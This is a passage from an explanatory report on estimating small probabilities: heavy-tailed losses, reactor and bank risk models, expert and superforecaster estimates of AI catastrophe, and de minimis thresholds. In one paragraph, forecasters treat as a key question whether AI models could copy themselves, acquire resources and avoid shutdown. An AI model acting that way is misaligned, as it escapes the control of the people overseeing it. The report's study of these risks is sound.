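| 1.1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 2,000 |

A loss of at least 1,000 times the minimum is 500 times as likely if the exponent is 1.1 as it is if the exponent is 2, but a short record may look much the same in both cases. If the exponent is 1.1, there is a 19% chance that none of 20 losses reaches ten times the minimum. If it is 2, there is an 18% chance that at least one does.

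Suppose the best estimate of the Pareto exponent from 20 losses is 1.5. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.9 to 2.2, and the chance of a loss 1,000 times the minimum could be anywhere from one in 560 to one in 4.7 million. With 100 losses, the range is still one in 4,600 to one in 270,000. Even these ranges hold only if the losses follow a Pareto distribution at every size above the minimum.

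### What extreme value theory adds

Extreme value theory allows a modeller to estimate a tail without knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution. For most standard distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow one family of curves:

P(loss > u + y, if loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the curve's scale, and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with exponent 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit. The modeller can fit the curve to only the largest losses, so that thousands of ordinary days do not determine the estimate for the worst ones.

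The theory does not specify how high the threshold must be, and raising it leaves fewer losses to fit. If a modeller keeps the worst 50 of 1,000 days and estimates ξ at 0.5, the standard error is about 0.2. Tail exponents within one standard error of that estimate range from about 1.4 to 3.5. The method also assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones.

It is still much better than fitting a bell curve to everything. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits one to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022, which have a mean of 0.031% and a standard deviation of 1.187%. On that curve, a one-day fall of 15% has a chance of about 5 in 10³⁷, but the index fell by more than 22% on one day in October 1987. The paper recommends using an upper bound on the probability when there are several candidate models.

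### Records of systems that have changed

A long record is of limited use if the system that produced it has since changed. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) warns against multiplying its accident probability by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later reactors would be different. Similarly, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes that if the industry learns from every accident, the next one happens at a plant that is not quite the same.

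AI systems change much faster than reactors. Suppose a hospital's AI service made one serious error in every 100,000 decisions last year, and the supplier now replaces the model. If there is a 90% chance that the new model is equally reliable and a 10% chance that it errs 100 times as often, the expected error rate is 10.9 times the old one. Ten more years of data on the old model would not change that ratio. A record of earlier updates would be more useful, but 20 harmless updates are compatible with a 14% chance that the next one will be harmful.

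New kinds of failure can also appear. Jackson and colleagues point out that the methods used for reactors assume engineers can broadly specify in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, and its errors can look like good answers. For example, an estimate of how often a model gives an obviously wrong dose provides little information about how often a more capable model gives a convincing but wrong one.

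### Calculated reactor risks and the accident record

Nuclear power offers one of the best historical tests, because engineers calculated the chance of core damage (severe damage to the reactor's fuel) before many accidents had happened. The rates below are per reactor per year.

| Basis | Rate of core damage |
|---|---|
| Calculated in 1975 for US reactors | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculated more recently for US reactors, average | 1 in 20,000 |
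| Calculated by makers for three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |
| US record, one accident in 3,840 reactor-years | About 1 in 3,300, with a range of 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 100,000 |
| World record to 2012, eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 1 in 1,900 |

The US figures come from NRC, and the makers' figures and world record from Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*.

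The US record is consistent with the 1975 calculation. At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%, so Three Mile Island may have been bad luck.

The worldwide accident record is harder to explain. At the same rate, the expected number of accidents is 0.76, and the chance of eight or more is about 1.4 in a million. But three of the eight happened at Fukushima because of one tsunami, and three others involved designs that the 1975 study had not examined. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) use stricter criteria and count three to five accidents, while a calculated rate of one in 10,000 gives an expected number of about one. They call the gap worrying but warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions.

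NRC objects that a global average doesn't account for differences between plants or the improvements made after each accident. This is a good reason not to apply the average to a particular US plant, but it doesn't show that the calculated rate is right. NRC accepts that modellers should re-examine their methods when the two rates differ greatly.

Raju concludes that the accident record rules out the makers' much lower figures with near certainty. The comparison is not quite fair, because the makers' figures are for new designs and the accidents happened at older reactors, but Raju finds the figures almost impossible to reconcile with the record even after allowing for exponential improvements in safety. Nobody could confirm the makers' figures from experience, because by the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one in ten million would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident, about 2,000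 times the world's total up to 2012.

When a calculated failure probability is too low, shared causes are a likely reason. According to Raju, General Electric claimed in 1966 that its reactors had a one in a million yearly chance of catastrophic failure, because three subsystems would each fail only once in 100 years. If a tenth of each subsystem's failures came from a cause common to all three, the chance would be about one in 1,000. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation gives too low a result because it cannot account for links between a reactor's protections and the events that start accidents. At Fukushima, the tsunami was such a link, since it both started the accident and disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators.

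Sornette and colleagues also studied the cost of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1952 and 2009. The losses followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.7, heavier than any in the Pareto table. Events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the calculated curves implied. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but they found no significant change in the shape of the tail. They conclude that the industry got better at preventing incidents but not at stopping them from getting worse. The evidence that it didn't get better at stopping them from getting worse is limited, because they compared groups of 25 events, and an exponent estimated from 25 events has a standard error of about 20%.

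The NRC compared calculated and observed reliability for five types of reactor safety system. The two agreed reasonably well for four, and the fifth had too little operating data to compare properly. Early studies had relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accident-triggering events occur, and those estimates turned out to be too high. Engineers can count pump and valve failures and correct their models because these failures are frequent enough, but they have far fewer chances to do that for the rare combinations of failures that melt a core.

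### Bank losses in 2007 and 2008

Banks can test their risk models every day by comparing their trading results with their estimated "value at risk", a loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, made this comparison for five large US banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the estimates. During the financial crisis, losses exceeded them on 2.7–4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% at the other two. A rate of 10% is about 25 days a year, instead of the expected two or three.

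Over the whole period, the rate of excess losses was statistically compatible with 1% at four of the five banks. A supervisor who checked only the long-run average would have accepted those four banks' models, even though almost all the excess losses came during the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the comparison in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* and found that the estimates became too cautious again after the crisis.

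The banks adjusted slowly because they used about three years of market history on average, so a month of turmoil made up less than 3% of the data. O'Brien and Szerszen built an alternative model that uses each bank's past trading results and gives more weight to recent swings. Before the crisis, losses exceeded its estimates on an average of 0.9% of days, close to the intended 1%. During the crisis it still underestimated the risk, but the excess losses no longer came in clusters. With extreme value theory added, the model estimated the average size of these excess losses reasonably well before the crisis but underestimated it during the crisis.

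In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs blamed one fund's losses on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that a single such loss should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years on a bell curve. In a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it occurs about once in 300 years of trading. Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails as an excuse because the loss would remain absurdly unlikely even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable, but the Student-t distribution raises the probability by far more than that. Several such losses in a row would still be almost impossible if the days were independent, so market conditions had probably changed as well. If daily swings had grown tenfold, 25 of the old standard deviations would be only 2.5 of the new ones.

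If an event happens that should be practically impossible under a model, that is strong evidence against the model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners blamed its 1998 collapse on a "10 sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations. Suppose an investor had been 99.9999% sure that the bell curve was right and had given the remaining one in a million chance to the Student-t distribution above. A 10-sigma loss has a chance of about 8 in 10²⁴ under the bell curve and about one in 4,800 under the Student-t. After one such loss, the investor should put the chance that the bell curve is right at about 4 in 10¹⁴. The safety report put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the same reasoning would give a 99.9% chance that the report had been flawed.

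### Reporting a tail estimate

Published uncertainty ranges usually leave out much of the uncertainty in a calculated probability. According to the NRC, the ranges for reactors typically cover uncertainty in the model's inputs, but not errors in the model itself or accidents outside its scope. Raju criticises reactor makers for giving accident frequencies to two decimal places, such as 7.08 × 10⁻⁷, when nobody understands a reactor and its surroundings that precisely.

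For the hospital with two AI providers, the report should give a range instead of the calculated one in 100,000. If the chance of a hidden dependency is between 1% and 20%, and the yearly chance of a joint outage with such a dependency is between one in 1,000 and one in 50, the total yearly chance of a joint outage is between about one in 50,000 and one in 250. The report should also say that most of this range comes from the modeller's judgement.

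The report should also state the assumptions that could change the result most, such as that the providers share no data centre and that customers leaving one will not overload the other. For each assumption, the modeller should give the chance that it is wrong and the evidence for that figure. The report should also explain what new information would change the estimate. If the contracts showed a shared data centre, for example, the central estimate would rise from one in 2,000 to about one in 100. If they showed no link, the estimate would fall, though not as far as one in 100,000, because contracts do not list every dependency. The report should have an expiry date, and the hospital should ask for a new estimate whenever either provider replaces its model or moves its servers.

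## How well do experts and forecasters judge small probabilities of AI catastrophe?

Planners can ask people to estimate the probability of a disaster even when there are no past cases to count and no agreed model. Researchers have done this for AI catastrophe on a large scale since 2022. The answers range from several per cent to one in tens of millions, depending on who answers and how the researchers word the question. General forecasting skill isn't enough to decide which answers to believe, because a skilled forecaster may still be unable to tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

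### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on a particular threat or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They estimated risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. For the tournament, an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed one in ten people alive, or more, within five years.

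The table gives the median answers. The figures for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for AI come from Big Think, and “experts” there means AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

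The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a forecast for 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

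The format may also be to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement describe anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One commenter cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed were probably unusual. The expert sample was also skewed from the start, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI extinction is a common worry, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

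The institute later had a smaller group spend much longer on the subject, perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the result in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Of the 22 participants, those worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged, so a lack of time or effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

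By Bayes' rule, a sceptic moving from 0.1% to the other group's 25% would need evidence about 333 times as likely in a world heading for an AI disaster as in one that isn't. Both groups considered it important whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That finding would raise the sceptics' estimate to 1%, which corresponds to a ratio of about ten, and the sceptics gave it a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Even the most informative short-term question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

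The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe AI outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. These forecasts cover a wider range of outcomes, including the loss of half the population, so they are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about timing.

### Forecasters who predicted the other side well

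Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers scored how well participants predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the people who did this best gave far lower estimates of extinction from all causes. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth put the probability at 0.4% and the least accurate fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

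People who understand both sides of the argument may end up less worried, but at least part of the gap could arise because many people assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts extinction at 32% and assumes this will predict the other participants' forecasts badly, while someone at 2% or 3% will do quite well without understanding anyone's arguments. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. The score also measures knowledge of other participants' opinions, so if most of them are wrong about AI, predicting their forecasts accurately does not show an understanding of the risk.

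### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

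| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same general improvement in AI drove all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four happened, and the experts' figures about one in 500.

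Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, but they did not necessarily underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe as well. Faster progress weakens any low estimate of the risk that relied on slow progress. It is weaker evidence against estimates that relied on something else, such as confidence that people would keep capable systems under control. For example, the sceptics in the 22-person study gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and still put the risk at 0.1%.

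Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that predicts no change. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. A planner therefore can't use the scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

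Thirty-eight questions are also far too few to test small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 38 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens. That result had a 68% chance if the true probability was 1%, and a 96% chance if it was 0.1%. The forecaster's estimates could be ten times too high and the record would barely show it. This also helps explain the success of the no-change rule, which does well on rare events until one happens.

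### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. For comparison, the tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for probabilities as percentages. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' answers.

In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people from the same sample to give their estimates as a "1 in X" chance. Respondents first saw ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction fell from 5% in the percentage question to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times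 lower.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen, could explain both the high and the low answers. A person asked for a percentage thinks of numbers from 1 to 99, and 1% feels like "almost certainly not". A person who has just read about lightning and presidents thinks of odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. The low answers are no more trustworthy than the high ones. Their median for all causes of extinction combined was 15 times lower than the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids alone, which is about one in a million over a century.

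The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating them by showing some people the lightning example as 0.0003% and having others answer in the "1 in X" format after examples such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6). If the first group gave tiny answers and the second didn't, the examples would be responsible.

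Tournament participants answered in percentages, and the organisers did not report the same comparison for them. An institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller for participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the "1 in X" format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 33,000. When the institute published its check of the 38 questions, it still listed methods for low-probability forecasts among its future work.

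Some improvements would be easy to try. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), expected frequencies can be clearer than percentages for chances below 1%, but readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving the same figure in several formats. An interviewer could do this by telling an expert who answers "1%" that this means 10 in 1,000 and asking whether it still seems right. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion of the institute's plans, a commenter suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. The commenter also suggests checking answers against each other. For example, someone who gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for 80%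 of the risk, and may want to change one of the numbers.

Such checks would make the answers more consistent, but a consistent set of answers can still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Eighteen risks at 10% each

A larger and more recent survey produced much higher probabilities, but for a much milder kind of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered the same questions in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The study covered 24 risks, from privacy loss and fraud to weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations added no further safeguards. With "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

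In the Delphi study, a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible civilisation-scale harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. A hundred billion dollars is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and several years of AI-assisted fraud might reach that threshold without any single disaster. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The 10% in the Delphi study and the 3% in the tournament are therefore estimates of very different things, and the 10% figure doesn't show that experts have become more worried about extinction.

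The 18 answers can be tested for coherence. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The experts' estimates for the 18 risks can't be added up, because the risks overlap. The list has separate entries for false information, disinformation at scale and the loss of a shared reality, and one bad election could count under all three. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the same events lay behind all 18 risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 10%. The estimates are compatible with any total from 10% to near certainty. Researchers could ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any AI risk, then compare that answer with the other 24 to see how much overlap the expert had in mind.

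The way the study collected its answers may also have pushed the numbers up. For each risk, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and split it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Even a confident expert is more likely to give it 5% or 1% than 0.01%. The published figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise sharply. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 82%, the mean is 10%.

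The study's ranking of risks may be more useful than its percentages, because a bias that affects all 24 risks about equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest for expected severity.

### A simulated city with known probabilities

Testing how well someone judges small probabilities requires events whose true probabilities are known. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses events in computer games. The researchers run a simulated world to a certain point, save it, and write a report on its state and history. A forecaster reads the report and estimates the chance of various later events. The researchers then replay the world 1,000 times from the saved point with different random numbers. If a plane crash happens in 15 of the replays, its true probability is about 1.5%.

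One study tested AI forecasts of rare events in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, with disasters switched on and no player acting as mayor. It saved 15 cities at two points each. For each saved point, 24 AI models answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each of the next 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years, for a total of 3,000 questions per model. Events counted as rare if they happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. The 940 questions about rare events had an average true probability of 1.5%. Every model overestimated, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%, or about 3 to 20 times the true average. More capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a forecaster who answered 5% to every question.

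In a second game, FreeCiv, in which five civilisations compete, the models' average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, but the true average was 2%.

Choosing the questions by their true probability makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Suppose 100 cities have identical reports, but hidden details give 90 of them a 1% chance of a disaster and the other ten a 41% chance. A perfect forecaster who sees only the reports will say 5% for every city, because that is the average. If a tester then keeps only the cities with a true chance of 5% or less, the 90 remain, and the perfect forecaster's estimates appear five times too high. Lee and colleagues discuss this problem and warn that the models had less information than the simulator.

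Selection can't explain everything, though, because a simple forecast based on how often the same kind of event happened in other cities suffers from the same selection, and eight of the 24 models did worse than that forecast. In FreeCiv, 15 did. On the other hand, the researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting and asked 50 questions at a time, and they found that the size of the bias depends on such details. The Micropolis prompt also told the models they would be scored by squared error, which gives a forecaster who wants a good score little reason to think hard about small probabilities. Under that rule, saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million worsens the expected score by 0.0001 points, while saying 40% when it is 50% worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

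On FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, however, every model's forecasts were too low on average. When asked how large a quantity would become, such as a civilisation's population, the models also set their upper estimates too low. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in forecasts 150 turns ahead. In forecasts of real measles cases from US records, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks. A language model used in place of human experts in a risk model might therefore overstate the chance that a named disaster happens and understate how large the losses would be.

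These results provide very little evidence about how well forecasters judge chances of one in a million. An event that rare has a 99.9% chance of never occurring in 1,000 replays, and would then be left out of the rare set. If it does occur once, its measured probability is one in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. A tester also can't extrapolate from the 1.5% events, because a forecaster whose estimates are three times too high at 1.5% might be three times or 10,000 times too high at one in a million. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes more generally that good overall calibration, where events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, does not imply good calibration for extremes.

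For simulated cities, more computing power could solve this. One ten-year replay takes about 0.11 seconds on a single processor core, so 1,000 cores could run the 100 million replays needed to estimate a one in a million chance in about three hours. People could take the same test, which would give the first direct evidence of whether superforecasters can judge such small probabilities. Doing well in Micropolis would still be weak evidence of skill at judging AI catastrophe, because a city simulator has fixed rules that a forecaster can learn.

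### Combining answers that differ by a factor of ten billion

A planner usually gets a single number that combines many experts' estimates. When the experts disagree enough, that number depends mostly on how their estimates were combined. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. The table combines only those two estimates, using three methods.

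| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 1 in 20 |
| Average their logarithms (the geometric mean) | 1 in a million |
| Average the two values of X in "1 in X" | 1 in 50 billion |

The tournament used medians, which a few extreme answers can't distort. But when a group is split, one changed answer can move the median a lot. If 51 experts say one in a million and 50 say 10%, the median is one in a million. If one of the 51 switches to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

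Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains why asking more people may not help. In a large collection of expert forecasts with known outcomes, the errors were very heavy-tailed. In simulations with such errors, the average may never settle because new outliers keep moving it. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse then makes the result worse. Cooke recommends asking each expert for a full probability distribution instead of a single number, and combining the distributions. With this method, more experts and more diversity improve accuracy, and giving more weight to experts who have performed well improves it further.

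The warning applies most directly to quantities with no upper limit, such as the cost of an AI outage. Suppose one expert expects a loss of $1 billion and another expects $1 trillion. Their average, about $500 billion, depends almost entirely on the second answer. If the experts give distributions instead, the first might put the chance of a loss above $100 billion at 2% and the second at 60%. Averaging these with equal weights gives 31%, and no single answer can push the average above 100%.

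No probability can exceed 1, so the average of experts' estimates eventually settles as more experts are surveyed, but it can still depend almost entirely on a few of them. If 99 experts say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 1,000.

Weighting forecasts by each forecaster's accuracy would be hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because it needs questions with known answers that test the relevant skill. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate participants would have changed the long-run estimates very little. Combining forecasts did work well on the short-run questions, where the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

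### What tournaments leave out

Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, and two colleagues call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). Their reasons are that the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow, and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. They propose changes to the method, some of which the 2022 tournament tried.

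In an earlier paper, Tetlock and Nassim Taleb pointed out that tournaments mostly ask whether an event will happen, while people who have to live with the event also care how bad it is. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that an AI outage will last more than a day next year, but one expects it to cost $1 billion and the other $1 trillion. Their scores will be identical, but their expected losses are $10 million and $10 billion. When losses have a heavy tail, most of the risk comes from the severity that a yes-or-no question ignores, so a forecaster with a good tournament record may still misjudge how much to prepare. Asking for a rough exceedance curve would reduce the problem, but forecasters would then have to judge even smaller probabilities.

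### Are the estimates reliable enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They say forecasters have no similar past events to count, and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers have for an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and since nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare, they see no reason for a government to defer to anyone's estimate. They favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify.

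The evidence mostly supports the view that these estimates are unreliable. Changing the question changed the public's answer by a factor of 750,000, and the check of the 38 questions gave no reason to prefer one group's estimate over another's. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The objection also applies to modelled estimates, such as Carlsmith's chain of six premises, because people supply the inputs.

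Karger counters that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. A legislator who votes against an AI safety law has assumed that the risk is too small to justify the law's costs. Publishing the numbers at least lets people see where they disagree.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like experts on AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials, and the paper argues that rough, contested expert judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. It rightly treats the difference between the two cases as one of degree, but the difference is large. The engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights and knew that cold made the material stiffer. They could explain which part would fail and why, and their warning didn't depend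 on whether the chance was 1% or 10%. Experts on AI catastrophe can describe possible mechanisms but have much less evidence of that kind.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides. They examine forecasts of when AI will match people at most valuable work, and find that too few have resolved to check anyone's calibration. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose and organise scenarios rather than optimise around a single estimate. They also want forecasters to say how a policy would change the outcome, because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether acting would make it less likely.

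Such conditional forecasts can narrow a dispute without ending it. If experts and superforecasters agreed that a safety rule would halve the risk of AI extinction, it would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk by the experts' estimate and 0.19 by the superforecasters'. They would still differ by a factor of about eight on the size of the rule's benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with many of their critics about backup systems, emergency plans and other measures that would be useful after many kinds of disaster. They disagree about expensive measures that make sense only if the risk is high, and current risk estimates are least useful for deciding whether to adopt those measures.

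Some of their critics might reply that a government needs only the order of the risks to set its priorities, but the estimates agree only partly on that order. Superforecasters in the tournament and Ord, in a 2020 book, both put AI above nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But their estimates would give a government opposite advice on how to divide its budget between the other two threats. Superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while Ord considered an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about 30 times as likely as one from nuclear war. Extinction and existential catastrophe are defined slightly differently, but the difference is hardly large enough to explain the reversal.

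Forecasters could build a more useful record on smaller AI failures by estimating each month the chance that a given provider will be down for more than 6, 24 or 72 hours. Ten providers would give 120 forecasts a year for each duration. If forecasters kept giving a 1% chance of an outage longer than 72 hours, two and a half years without one would begin to show that their estimates were too high. The record still couldn't test claims of one in a million, but the chance of a three-day outage is much more useful than the chance of extinction to a hospital deciding how many nurses to train.

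## When is it reasonable to treat a small probability as negligible?

A hospital that trains nurses for a three-day AI outage doesn't also train them for a meteorite strike, because it can't prepare for everything. Planners can formalize this choice with a de minimis threshold, a stated probability below which they treat a risk as zero when making a decision. The rule saves a lot of work, but it becomes doubtful when the possible loss is enormous, because even a tiny probability of such a loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

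### One in a million a year

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes a yearly risk of death below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between those limits, people may run a risk for its benefits if companies keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with a person's overall risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra one in a million raises that risk by 0.01 per cent.

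However, companies must still reduce risks below HSE's one-in-a-million threshold where that is reasonably practicable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, but HSE still enforced the rules firmly because some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants at higher risk than average.

What a probability means also depends on the period it covers. According to the National Academies, the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, and that the risk for most people should be no more than one in a million. Spread over 70 years, a lifetime risk of one in a million is about 1 in 70 million a year.

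The best practical argument for thresholds is that attention is limited. Suppose an inspectorate has 50 inspectors and 10,000 hazards. If it examines them all, each hazard gets about one working day a year. If it drops 9,500 of them, the other 500 get about 22 days each, and the inspectors may find faults they would miss in a single day. Regulators already ignore small risks when resources are scarce, and the National Academies say the de minimis approach would probably formalise that practice. But inspectors should consider both probability and harm when choosing hazards, and spend more time on a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people than on a 1 in 100 chance of killing one.

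### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have another argument for neglecting small probabilities, which applies even to people with unlimited time. In Pascal's mugging, Nick Bostrom's 2009 thought experiment, a stranger promises a victim an enormous but implausible reward in exchange for money. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) uses a threat instead: the stranger will order a nuclear strike unless the victim hands over a wallet. If the victim thinks the threat has a one in a billion chance of being real, and the strike would kill several billion people, then refusing causes several deaths on average, which matters far more than a wallet. Lowering the probability to one in 100 billion doesn't help much, because the stranger can threaten something worse.

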